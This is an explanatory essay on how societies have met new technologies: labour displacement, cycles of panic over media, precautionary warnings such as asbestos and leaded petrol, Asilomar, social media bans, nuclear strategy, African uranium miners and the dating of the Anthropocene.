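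Decca settled in 1943, and the two largest companies, RCA Victor and Columbia, gave in at the end of 1944. They agreed to pay a royalty on each record into a fund that hired musicians for free public concerts. Congress outlawed union-controlled funds in 1947, and after a second strike the union and the companies put an independent trustee in charge. Recorded music continued and the cinema jobs never came back, but for years the industry paid part of the cost of the change. The recording ban may also have hastened the decline of the big bands by giving solo singers two years with little competition.

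Juma's cases show that such disputes can end in various ways. They can't show how often new technologies meet resistance, because he chose technologies that had met it. They also can't show how often resistance succeeds, because a technology that opponents stopped early is unlikely to be well known.

### Horses, and whether jobs will return

In Britain and the United States, total employment has always recovered from new machinery in the long run, and many people infer that it always will. The standard objection is that demand for working horses never recovered after engines replaced them.

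For a century after the first steam engines, new technology, including railways, made horses more useful. In 1900 a defender of horses could have pointed out that people had been predicting their replacement since the first railways, and that horses were busier than ever. After cheap petrol engines arrived, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from a peak of more than 20 million to about 3 million by 1960.

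Gregory Clark, whose wage series appears above, writes in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed. His point is also a reply to a common argument from comparative advantage, the principle that it is worth giving a worker whatever task they are least bad at, even if a machine is better at everything. The principle implies that people will still have something to do, but not that the work will pay enough to live on.

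Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who study technology and work, replied in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) that people differ from horses in economically important ways. People can own machines and live on the income. They can vote for taxes and benefits, or revolt. They also want some services from other people, such as acting, sport and care. One could add that displaced workers can learn or invent another trade, while horses were used for little besides their muscle.

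These differences are real, but they protect different things. Owning shares or having a vote can protect a person's income, but neither guarantees a job. The taste for human company protects some jobs, though perhaps not enough for everyone. Only the ability to move into new work supports the original inference, and it helps only if people can do that work for a living wage. Such work has been plentiful since 1800, partly because each wave of machines replaced some human abilities and left others in demand. Whether the next machines will also leave some abilities in demand depends on what they can do, and past employment figures are no evidence of that.

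Schneider has argued elsewhere that the first Industrial Revolution may be the only precedent large enough to compare with coming changes in work. If so, the claim that jobs returned before rests largely on one episode. The hand spinners of that period could learn new skills, but they could not vote and few owned any machinery. Sixty years after the first spinning mills, many parishes still had little paid work for women.

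## Public alarm over new technologies, and how often it proved right

Workers who broke machines mostly feared for their pay, but other people have feared that new technologies would harm health or morals, especially those of children. In 1941 an American paediatrician, Mary Preston, published a study of several hundred children aged 6 to 16 who followed radio crime dramas and horror films. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted, and that many took in these stories "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". She reported that the children who consumed more of them were more nervous, ate and slept worse, and were in poorer general health.

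Few parents now worry about radio plays. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, by the psychologist Amy Orben (2020), treats Preston's study as an early example of a cycle of panic that has since restarted with each new medium.

### Orben's cycle

Orben divides the cycle into four stages:

1. **Concern forms.** A new technology takes up more and more of children's time. Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million in 1940. People assume that it affects every child in the same way and that nobody can control it, and they link it to some trend that already worries them, such as youth crime.
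2. **Politicians respond.** Opposing a new medium wins headlines and draws attention away from harder problems, such as inequality. In the 1950s American politicians took up the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham's claim that comic books contributed to delinquency. Politicians now usually also pay scientists to look for an answer.
3. **Research starts again.** Psychologists have no accepted theory of how media affect people, so they begin by asking whether the new medium as a whole harms children as a whole. Only later do they ask which children, which content, and whether unhappy children simply use it more. Researchers on film were already asking in 1933 how effects varied with age, sex and past experience, but those who studied later media went back to the general question.
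4. **Attention moves on.** The research comes too slowly to guide policy, and by then the technology is hard to change. A newer one appears, the public worries about that instead, and most people forget the earlier studies.

Orben's paper is a narrative review, with examples chosen to illustrate its argument. The examples are good evidence that worry about new technologies recurs, and people noticed this long ago. In 1935 the director of the Child Study Association of America listed the cinema, the car, the telephone and the cheap paperback among earlier invaders of the home that had frightened parents. But Orben had no rule for deciding which technologies to include and did not count those that children took up without much alarm, so the review can't show how regularly the worry recurs.

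Orben's cycle doesn't establish whether the fears were justified. In its fourth stage, people stop worrying because a newer technology has appeared, even if nobody has answered the original question. An American task force concluded that television violence was a major contributor to violent behaviour, although a large British study had already found that television did not make children more aggressive. *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* (2023) suggests another reason alarm fades: people who have grown up with a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. If so, concern would decline as generations replaced one another, whether or not the technology did any harm. Orben expects that someone will eventually invent a seriously harmful technology, and wants better research partly to catch it. People who cite the cycle to dismiss a new alarm go well beyond Orben's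 argument.

### Warnings that came true

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (two volumes, 2001 and 2013) collects cases in which early warnings proved right. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was damaging workers' health. Britain completed its ban on asbestos in 1999. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the consequences of ignoring the warnings include hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by inhaling the fibres.

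American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and the next year several workers who made the lead additive died of poisoning. Public health scientists warned that exhaust fumes would spread lead through every city. In 1926 a government committee found no good grounds for a ban but called for more research, most of which the industry then funded. Later studies linked lead from exhausts to lower intelligence in children. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

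The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* sets out the questions that each case study had to address, beginning with the date of the first credible scientific warning. The answers show that governments can ignore a sound warning for decades. They don't show how many equally credible warnings were mistaken, because every case in the first volume was one in which nobody acted in time. The editors asked industry for examples of precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable.

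To fill this gap, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, examined 88 alleged false alarms about health and the environment. Most came from a few books and articles by critics of regulation. To count as a false positive, a case had to meet two conditions: a government had taken measures against the suspected risk, and scientists could later say with at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. Their table of cases gives these totals:

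| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, was one of four false positives. It causes bladder cancer in rats, but by a mechanism that doesn't seem to operate in people. The other three were restrictions on irradiated food, a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 in case a crop disease returned. Only the saccharin and irradiation cases involved fear of a technology.

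Critics had cited these cases as false alarms, but 28 of them turned out to be real risks. The number of false positives is small in large part because of how they are defined. The fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false and lowered vaccination rates in Britain, but it doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine. This rule makes sense for judging regulators but not for judging public alarm. If all eleven alarms that didn't lead to regulation were false, there would be 15 false alarms and 28 real risks. The true number of false alarms is lower, because the eleven include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women.

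The count of real risks is also disputed. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objects that Hansen and colleagues, in an earlier version of the study, called many highly uncertain risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measured values. The evidence on some of the undecided cases has also changed since the study. A 2024 review for the World Health Organization found that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

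In the 1970s, a team led by Edward Lawless found more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology had alarmed the public, and studied 45 that they hoped were representative. They had not compiled the list to prove a point about regulation. The sociologist Allan Mazur later took 31 of these cases, from 1948 to 1971, and used thirty more years of evidence to judge whether the warnings were valid. Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that 18 were valid and 13 were not.

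That is probably the fairest estimate available, though it rests on a few cases and one scholar's verdicts. Scholars sometimes disagree about the same case. Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, the American government warned that some cranberries contained a weedkiller that caused cancer in rats. Mazur counts this as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner list it as undecided.

### What the collections leave out

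If someone chooses past alarms by how they turned out, the resulting list can't show what share came true, even if every entry is accurate. For example, a list of amusing old fears will include radio addiction but leave out asbestos, while a list of disasters will do the opposite.

Even a complete list of alarms would leave out technologies that nobody feared. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as safe replacements for the poisonous gases in refrigerators, and for more than forty years hardly anyone suspected that they destroyed the ozone layer. To test whether alarm is a useful sign of danger, a historian would have to compare how often feared and unfeared technologies caused harm. Nobody seems to have done this. A reviewer of Mazur's book pointed out that no comparable study existed even of warnings that got little publicity, went unheeded and proved true.

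### Recombinant DNA

The alarm over genetic engineering is hard to class as right or wrong. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, joined DNA from a monkey virus that can cause tumours to genes from the bacterium *E. coli*. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that such DNA might get into living *E. coli*, which thrives in the human gut. Berg had no plans to put it there, but held off further work because he could not be certain that his staff were safe. By the summer of 1973 other scientists had given *E. coli* an antibiotic-resistance gene.

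In July 1974 Berg and colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to suspend certain experiments until they could assess the dangers. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists, and decided by a large majority that the work should resume under strict rules.

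The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for most of the research, issued the rules in July 1976. They matched the precautions to the experiment in two ways:

- Physical containment had four levels. The lowest, P1, required ordinary good laboratory practice. P3 required negative air pressure, so that air flowed into the laboratory and not out of it, and P4 required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving.
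- Biological containment had three. EK1 used a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that rarely settles in the human gut. EK2 used strains so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside. EK3 required scientists to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

The Asilomar participants had agreed that standards should be strictest at the beginning and change as knowledge improved. By about 1978 American scientists had carried out more than 250 studies, and some of those who had called for the pause said their view of the risks had changed strikingly. The institutes relaxed the rules in stages and had removed most of the restrictions by the early 1980s. The episode probably delayed the research by two or three years at most.

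Scientists still explain the lack of accidents in different ways. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, writes that those who had seen no risk were right, since researchers had done hundreds of millions of experiments without harming public health. But he also credits the conference with identifying and reducing the perceived risks. The National Library of Medicine calls the rules an effective way to avoid potential problems, whereas *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (2025) says fears of Frankenstein-like microbes seem to have been greatly overstated.

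A safe record under strict containment could mean that the precautions prevented accidents or that there were none to prevent. The years after the rules were relaxed are better evidence. Laboratories did most of this work with ordinary precautions and still nothing happened, so the risk from ordinary experiments was probably very small. This is weaker evidence about the most dangerous experiments, which remained under tight control. By that standard, the 1976 rules come close to a false positive, but recombinant DNA is not among the 88 cases that Hansen and Tickner examined, and most scientists remember Asilomar as a success. It was reasonable for its organisers to ask for time to find out whether the danger was real, even though most of it turned out not to be.

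### Children and social media

Orben takes part in the current dispute as well as writing its history. In 2019 Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that their use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Jean Twenge, an American psychologist who blames smartphones and social media for rising teenage depression, replied that this figure combined too many activities and that the link was stronger for girls who used social media heavily. Both could be right, since the average effect can be small even if a few children are strongly affected. Neither finding shows whether the social media use came before the unhappiness or after it.

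Newer research examines the age at which children start using social media. Gilbert (2026), in *Delaying children’s first use of social media may protect mental health*, reports that parents, schools and the age of first use may matter as much as restricting access to platforms. Families who delay probably differ from others, so it is hard to know how much of the benefit comes from the delay itself.

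Governments have acted without waiting for an answer. Since December 2025 an Australian law has required the main social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep out children under 16. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have since moved towards similar laws. It also describes one of the first evaluations, in which researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia questioned 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 before the law took effect and again three months afterwards. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms. About two thirds had met an age check, often one that just asked for their age, and between 15% and 19% had used a fake account.

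Daily use stayed the same among children of 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16. The ban doesn't cover the oldest group, so use at 14 and 15 might also have risen without it. If so, the small fall understates the ban's effect. Even so, the study can't show whether the alarm about social media is justified, because it measured use, not mental health, and use changed too little to show what would happen if children stopped.

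The timing fits Orben's account better than the outcome does. Australia acted more than twenty years after Facebook launched, when most teenagers already had accounts. Orben cites David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, who argued in 1980 that by the time people can see the harm a technology does, controlling it has become slow and expensive. But worry about social media has led to laws in one country and planned laws in several more, so it has not simply given way to a newer worry.

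### Whether a familiar alarm is likely to be wrong

People often reason that because earlier generations panicked about novels and radio, the latest alarm is probably another panic. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) argues more cautiously that since portable cameras and other devices caused privacy panics that later subsided, at least some current concerns about AI may subside too. That may well happen, but it wouldn't necessarily mean the concerns were mistaken. People who no longer object to cameras in the street may have got used to having less privacy.

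How much an alarm should change anyone's mind depends on how often alarms greet harmful and harmless technologies:

odds of harm after an alarm = odds of harm before × (chance of alarm if harmful ÷ chance of alarm if harmless)

As an invented example, suppose that 20 of every 100 new technologies do serious harm and that people raise the alarm about all 100. The fraction in brackets is then 1, so the alarm carries no information. Four in five alarms will be false, but someone who dismisses them all as panics will still be wrong about 20 technologies. If people instead raise the alarm about every harmful technology but only half of the harmless ones, 20 of 60 alarms will be true, and an alarm is a reason to be somewhat more concerned than before. Even a perfectly regular cycle of panic would therefore make the panic irrelevant at most, and would not make the next technology any safer.

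Some features of a warning seem to help predict whether it is true. Resources for the Future reports that alarms in Mazur's sample were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government agent or a campaign group. They were also more often true when they did not coincide with other health scares, while the amount of hype made no difference. These patterns have exceptions. Rachel Carson, who warned about DDT and other pesticides in *Silent Spring* (1962), was a writer with some scientific training, not a researcher at an institution, whereas Preston published in a medical journal.

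Precedents are more useful when they share the cause of the feared harm. Asbestos is dangerous partly because the body cannot clear its long, thin fibres. Knowing this, toxicologists tested carbon nanotubes, a new industrial material, and reported in 2008 that long ones caused the same kind of inflammation in mice as asbestos.

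## The nuclear age as a test case: strategy, uranium mines and sediment

Nobody has ever fought a war with hydrogen bombs, so there is no precedent to learn from in the way that toxicologists could learn about nanotubes from asbestos. Many people concluded in 1945 that a new age had begun, and few claims of a rupture are so well documented. Historians can compare this claim with what states did, using government plans and minutes; with how uranium miners worked, using mining companies' radiation measurements; and with the fallout in lake sediment.

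### An age that only extinction can end

Günther Anders, a German-Jewish philosopher who had studied under Heidegger and fled the Nazis in 1933, made the claim in its most extreme form. In his view, as the magazine Compact reports, a new age began on the day the bomb fell on Hiroshima, and it is also the last age. The Brazilian newspaper O Popular quotes the central passage of his "Theses for the Atomic Age", which makes roughly this argument:

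1. What sets the present age apart is that people can destroy humanity at any moment.
2. This possibility is permanent, since people can dismantle bombs but cannot forget how to build them.
3. The age can therefore end only when humanity does, and no other age can follow it.

In *Reflections on the H Bomb* (1956), Anders divided all history into three chapters. In the first, all people are mortal. In the second, which he associated with the Nazi death camps, all people can be exterminated. In the third, mankind as a whole can be exterminated. He added in *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957) that the victims would include past generations, because he thought that if nobody remained to remember the past, it would be as though nothing had ever happened.

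The argument doesn't show that humanity will destroy itself. If the chance of self-destruction is 10% in the first decade and halves in every decade after that, it never reaches zero, but humanity has about an 81% chance of avoiding self-destruction for ever. Anders could accept this, because he said that the age would be the last even if it went on for ever. But then it is the last because he chose to define the age by this one possibility. People in the year 3000 might still be able to destroy themselves and yet differ from people in 1945 in every other way that interests a historian.

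His date is also too early. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, and the United States had very few others. An American raid on Tokyo with incendiary bombs had killed a comparable number of people in one night in March 1945. The power to destroy whole societies came with the hydrogen bombs of the 1950s and the arsenals that followed, which reached about 70,000 warheads worldwide by the mid-1980s. Even those might not have killed everyone. In 2022 a team led by the climate scientist Lili Xia estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people, mostly because smoke would block sunlight and ruin harvests, but there would be survivors. It is safer to say that over some twenty years people gained the power to end civilisation.

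### Making what nobody can imagine

Anders thought that the danger was so great partly because people cannot take it in. He called this the "Promethean gap", after the Titan in Greek myth who gave people fire. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, lists several versions of it, including gaps between making and imagining, between doing and feeling, and between knowledge and conscience. Applied to the bomb, the argument runs as follows:

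1. Imagination and feeling have a limited capacity. A person can mourn one murder victim or repent of one murder, but not a million.
2. The power to make and destroy things has no such limit, and has grown far beyond that capacity.
3. People hold back from a crime partly because they can picture its effects, so a crime too large to picture is easier to commit.
4. Many people share the work of building and launching a bomb. Each sees only a small task and can do it with a clear conscience.
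5. People must therefore train their imagination until it matches what they can do. Anders admitted that this might prove impossible.

There is good evidence for the first step. In an American survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Most people apparently pictured one oily bird and based their answer on that.

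The third step is weaker. The Mongol soldiers who massacred the people of Baghdad in 1258 killed at close quarters and could see what they were doing. Distance and division of labour may make mass killing easier, but people have carried it out without either. Even when machines do help, the gap is older than the atomic bomb. Anders himself used the Nazi exterminations as an example, and the crews who firebombed Tokyo were in much the same position as the crew over Hiroshima.

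His proposed remedy may be less hopeless than he feared. In October 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed, a reaction that years of briefings had not produced. Historians disagree about how much the film influenced his later arms talks with the Soviet Union.

Dawsey, writing for a socialist magazine, objects that Anders blamed a weakness shared by all humans and so lost sight of who controls technology and who profits from it. Anders had called it absurd to separate a middle-class atom bomb problem from a working-class one. He was right in the sense that fallout reaches people regardless of income. But the people who dug the uranium experienced the nuclear age very differently from those who decided to build the bombs.

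### What the bomb should have changed between states

Bernard Brodie, an American strategist, argued in 1946 that armed forces had previously existed to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them", meaning the purpose of the whole military establishment. This became the starting point of nuclear revolution theory. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the fullest version in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). His argument depends less on the size of the explosions than on a second-strike capability, the ability to suffer a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker:

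1. If both sides have a second-strike capability, neither can win a war, because the loser can still destroy the winner.
2. Each state is then safe from conquest, even if its rival has many more weapons.
3. A small clash could grow into a nuclear war by accident, so both sides will behave cautiously.
4. States that are safe from conquest have little reason to compete for the things that used to make them safe.

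Avey (2023), in *Just Like Yesterday?*, sets out what should follow. War between nuclear states should be very unlikely, arms races should stop, and allies and strategic territory should matter less. Jervis also expected crises to be rare. The record agrees with only some of this:

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| No major war between nuclear states | None so far, though India and Pakistan have fought limited clashes |
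| Arms races stop once both sides can retaliate | The superpowers went on adding warheads until the 1980s, and China is now expanding its arsenal quickly |
| Allies matter less | NATO grew from 16 members at the end of the Cold War to 32 in 2024 |
| Territory matters less | Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022 |
| Crises are rare | Berlin in 1958–61 and Cuba in 1962, then fewer between the superpowers |

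The last two rows are weaker evidence against the theory than they seem. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the invasion doesn't contradict the prediction about war between nuclear states, and Western governments have sent Ukraine arms but not armies, the sort of caution Jervis expected. The Berlin and Cuban crises came when the Soviet Union was only beginning to acquire a reliable second-strike capability. The arms race is a bigger problem for the theory, because it continued long after both sides could retaliate.

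### Why a stalemate is hard to keep

In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, Lieber and Press (2021) explain the continued rivalry by disputing the second and fourth steps of the argument. They accept that no state would knowingly start a suicidal war. But they think a stalemate, in which neither side can escape destruction, is hard to create, maintain and rely on.

Deterrence is hard to create because an arsenal deters only if enough of it would survive a surprise attack. Suppose a country has 20 missiles and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so a cautious attacker would not take the risk. If better satellites and guidance raise the attacker's chance against each missile to 99%, the chance of destroying all 20 rises to 82%. To bring it back down to 12%, the defender would need about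 210 missiles or a way of hiding the ones it has.

These figures are invented, but they show why a country may feel unsafe even though it has not lost any weapons. Lieber and Press argue that even the Soviet Union, with all its scientists, needed more than a decade of arms racing to deploy a secure force. They expect newer nuclear states such as North Korea to face the same difficulty for longer, because sensors and accuracy keep improving.

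A stalemate can also fail to deter smaller attacks. The side with the weaker army may threaten to use nuclear weapons first. That threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicide, so the weaker side builds smaller, more flexible weapons to make the threat more credible. The stronger side then has a reason to build forces that can destroy those weapons. Both sides end up in an arms race, although each already has enough bombs to ruin the other.

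Jervis explained the same behaviour differently. In *Book Review Roundtable*, a collection of essays introduced by Gavin on Jervis's book, Nina Tannenwald describes the behaviour as a failure to give up old habits of thought, which Jervis called "conventionalization". Generals and presidents kept counting weapons as if the side with more would win, because that had been true of tanks and battleships. Some wanted superiority only because they believed it impressed the other side. Tannenwald adds that many leaders found accepting vulnerability politically and psychologically unbearable. Nixon believed in the value of superiority, Reagan tried to build a shield against missiles, and in 2002 George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty that had limited such shields.

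This answer makes the theory difficult to test, because leaders who relax can be said to have understood the nuclear revolution and leaders who compete to have misunderstood it. Jervis's argument is more convincing as advice to leaders than as a prediction of what they will do. Lieber and Press's objection that some of the competition was sensible applies even to the advice.

The Berlin crisis shows why the number of weapons or crises is a poor measure of how much the bomb changed. In a July 1961 paper, the economist Thomas Schelling advised President Kennedy to use a few nuclear weapons if the West began to lose a fight over the city, to send a message rather than to win the battle. According to an adviser, the paper deeply impressed Kennedy. Gavin points out that the Soviet leaders might easily have mistaken such a message for the start of a general war. He also doubts that the crisis would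 have happened without nuclear weapons, since the United States would hardly have promised to defend a city a hundred miles inside enemy territory and surrounded by a much larger army. The weapons may have caused the crisis, kept it from becoming a war and prevented anyone from settling it. On this account, rivalry continued, but nuclear weapons changed what it was about and how leaders conducted it.

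### Whether the power itself is the revolution

Someone who agrees with Anders can accept everything Lieber and Press say, because in this view the revolution is the power to end civilisation, whatever governments do with it. Anders even expected governments to misuse that power. He wrote that the people who control the bomb cannot help treating it as a means to ordinary ends, including the interests of a political party. Continued rivalry would then be a symptom of the danger rather than evidence that nothing had changed.

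This is a good reply, because nuclear revolution theory is mainly about how states respond to a weapon, while Anders's claim is about what the weapon can do. An old kind of rivalry with a new kind of weapon is still a new situation, since the losers of earlier arms races could not destroy the winners. But if no behaviour could count against Anders's claim, no behaviour can support it either. Its defenders have to rely on physics, climate models and counts of warheads, which date the change to the 1950s and 1960s.

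### Eighty years without a great-power war

Most of the theory's critics accept its main prediction. As Avey notes, they agree that nuclear war and major conventional war between nuclear states are unlikely, and no two great powers have fought a full-scale war since 1945. (Chinese and American troops did fight each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, so this depends on not counting China as a great power then.)

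How surprising the peace is depends on how often such wars used to happen. Between 1815 and 1945, great powers fought one another in about seven wars, from the Crimean War to the Second World War, or one every 19 years. If wars started at random at that rate, as in the Poisson process used above for inventions, the chance of 81 years without one would be about 1%, which suggests that something changed. If only the two world wars count, the rate is one every 65 years and the chance of an 81-year gap is 29%, so the peace would hardly be surprising.

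Even if something did change, the bomb may not have been the cause. After 1945 two states were far stronger than all the others, Western Europe's old rivals became allies, trade grew, and most leaders remembered the last war. And if the Soviet Union took more than a decade to build a secure retaliatory force, the first years of peace came before the stalemate that is supposed to explain them. Fear of even a few bombs may have kept the peace in those years, but that is a different theory from Jervis's.

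The peace is also weak evidence that nuclear deterrence is safe. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year since 1945, the world would still have had a 44% chance of reaching 2026 without one. The peaceful record is therefore consistent with both that level of risk and one close to zero. Deterrence may also have made war rarer but much worse, and the years without war are evidence only of its rarity.

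### Uranium miners in Madagascar and Gabon

The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb came from the Belgian Congo. Hecht (2012) estimates in *An elemental force* that African mines supplied between 20% and 50% of the Western world's uranium each year of the Cold War. Yet few histories of the nuclear age mention the miners. In *Africa and the Nuclear World*, Hecht (2009) used company archives and interviews to find out how the miners worked and who measured their radiation exposure.

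Hecht's broader subject is rupture-talk, the claim by writers and politicians that nuclear technology had opened a new age. Supporters of nuclear power promised national greatness, while opponents warned of unprecedented danger. Hecht argues that both groups treated nuclear things as exceptional, and that governments built this belief into agencies, budgets and instruments. France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, monitored radiation in its mines in France with the same equipment it used in reactors. It published papers on the results, and in 1958 its safety division declared that no worker had received too much radiation.

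Those papers left out the CEA's mines in southern Madagascar, which opened in 1953 under French rule and closed in 1967. Hecht interviewed former workers there in 1998. They remembered jackhammer work, rockfalls and lost limbs, but also good wages, which some had spent on cattle. They had not known what the ore was for, and most had never heard of nuclear weapons. When Hecht explained, they laughed, and one asked why foreigners wanted it. The interviews show that some of the people who supplied the uranium had not shared in a supposedly global change of outlook. They don't refute Simon's argument that people have expected unprecedented change since 1945, because that argument concerns Western societies.

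The division of labour in Madagascar was typical of colonial mines. rax (2011), in *Reading Notes*, quotes Hecht's earlier article on rupture-talk, which describes French engineers in charge, Merina people working as technicians, mechanics and drivers, and local Tandroy people working as guards, porters and rock-breakers. Merina technicians who wanted to be treated as the equals of the French had to leave for mines in Gabon or Niger, and even there the Frenchmen they worked beside never reported to them.

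Some workers in the CEA's own quarries wore dosimeters, which record a person's exposure to radiation, but private contractors who sold ore to the CEA did not use them. Managers used the readings only to decide whether someone should change jobs that month. They did not measure radon, the radioactive gas that uranium gives off. Radon decays into particles that lodge in the lungs and can cause cancer decades later. Hecht found no sign that anyone had added up the workers' doses, and nobody can do so now. The ore did appear in the scientific literature, because it was unusually radioactive and French plants had to handle it with extra care.

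### How a manager ended overexposure on paper

At Mounana in Gabon, where a company part-owned by the CEA began producing uranium in 1961, managers kept better records. The first director, Xavier des Ligneris, came from the CEA and treated radiation as a special hazard. He required miners to wear film badges, which he sent to France for analysis, and had technicians sample the air for radon. He was alarmed to find that average radon levels in the tunnels regularly exceeded the limit, sometimes by a factor of twelve, and that many employees reached their annual exposure limit in less than eight months. He moved overexposed workers to safer jobs until he feared running out of skilled men, then paid for better ventilation, after which radon levels fell.

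In mid-1968 the company's other owner, which wanted lower costs, replaced him with Christian Guizol. Radon rose again, and in November 1969 seventy-eight workers exceeded the limit. Guizol noticed that international guidelines used a different formula from the French ones, and that switching to it would in effect triple the radon he could allow. He made the change and called it "more advantageous" to the company. From March 1970 no worker exceeded the limit, though the air was not necessarily any cleaner. Four years later a Gabonese official presented the mine's safety programme at an international conference without mentioning why the limit had changed.

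Miners learned whether they had to change jobs, but not what their doses were. Marcel Lekonaguia, a shift boss who developed a lasting cough, asked for his medical file, but the company doctor refused to give it to him. Lekonaguia then began keeping his film badges, hoping that an independent expert would one day read them. Other workers probably kept theirs too, since in some months of the mid-1980s more than a quarter of the badges were not returned.

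The mine closed in 1999. In 2005 former workers formed an association to demand health checks and compensation, and began working with French campaigners and an independent radiation laboratory. A visiting team interviewed nearly 500 former employees in 2006. Most said that nobody had given them radiation training or told them their readings. After the campaigners published the results in Paris in 2007, the company that had inherited the mine announced a health-monitoring centre in Mounana.

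### Why rupture-talk is more than a mistake

Rupture-talk, as Hecht uses the term, can be partly true. Hecht accepts that enough nuclear explosions could destroy the planet and that radiation can cause cancer, and doesn't use the term to imply that nothing changed for the miners. Hecht mostly studies what people do with claims of a new age, which is a separate question from whether the claims are accurate.

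The talk had practical effects because special rules, money and equipment went to whatever counted as nuclear. In mainland France uranium mines counted, so their workers had dosimeters and safety inspectors with some power over managers. Mines in the United States did not count, and although the Atomic Energy Commission bought all the country's uranium ore, it left radon in the mines to state regulators and other agencies with little expertise or authority. The United States did not set a national limit until 1967 or introduce compensation for early miners until 1990. In Madagascar the lack of nuclear talk harmed workers, who could not ask for protection from radiation because they had never heard of it. In Gabon, decades later, miners gained allies by insisting that their work had been nuclear all along.

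Governments also described uranium as exceptional or ordinary depending on what suited them. *Nuclear Others* (Wellerstein, 2012), a review of Hecht's book on the uranium trade, describes how President Bongo of Gabon argued that uranium was an ordinary commodity, so producers should set its price as they did for oil. President Diori of Niger argued that uranium should cost more because it was not an ordinary commodity.

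Wellerstein points out that Hecht's evidence comes largely from colonial powers and mining companies, which often kept poor records or none, and that South African officials destroyed theirs at the end of apartheid. Hecht's interviews in Madagascar took place more than thirty years after the mines closed. Without doses or medical follow-up, nobody can say how many miners the radiation killed. French managers also underestimated the danger to white miners, some of whom got cancer, so colonial rule does not fully explain why the danger was underestimated. The archive is much better evidence that working relations continued across the supposed break, and that official categories determined whose exposure was recorded. This continuity is compatible with a break in military power, because uranium for new weapons could be mined under existing working relations.

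### Plutonium at the bottom of Crawford Lake

In 2001 the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen proposed that people had changed the planet so much that the Holocene, the geological epoch that began 11,700 years ago, was over. He called the new epoch the Anthropocene. In 2009 geologists set up a working group to decide whether it should be added to the official geological time scale.

An epoch needs a starting point that geologists can trace to the same date all over the world, usually a particular layer of rock or sediment. The working group chose a layer at the bottom of Crawford Lake in Ontario. The lake is so deep and still that its sediment settles in undisturbed annual bands, which can be counted like tree rings. Plutonium, which hardly occurs in nature, increases sharply in the bands from the early 1950s. The group proposed to begin the Anthropocene in 1952, the year the United States first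 tested a full-scale hydrogen bomb.

Other scientists had suggested earlier dates:

| Start | Marker | What it would date | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of years ago | Crop pollen, disturbed soil | The spread of farming | Farming reached different regions thousands of years apart |
| 1610 | A dip in carbon dioxide in Antarctic ice | The conquest of the Americas | The dip is small and scientists dispute its cause |
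| 1780s | Rising greenhouse gases in ice | Coal and the steam engine | The rise is too gradual to give a sharp line |
| 1952 | Plutonium from bomb tests | Hydrogen bombs and the post-war boom | The epoch would be shorter than a human lifetime |

In 2015 Simon Lewis and Mark Maslin proposed that the epoch began in 1610. They argued that war, enslavement and European diseases had killed some 50 million people in the Americas after 1492, and that forests grew back over their fields and took carbon dioxide out of the air. If they are right, an epoch supposedly defined by human power began with ships and germs rather than a new machine. Crutzen had suggested the 1780s, because of James Watt's improvements to the steam engine. But as Crafts found, steam power was too rare before 1830 to affect British growth much, let alone the atmosphere.

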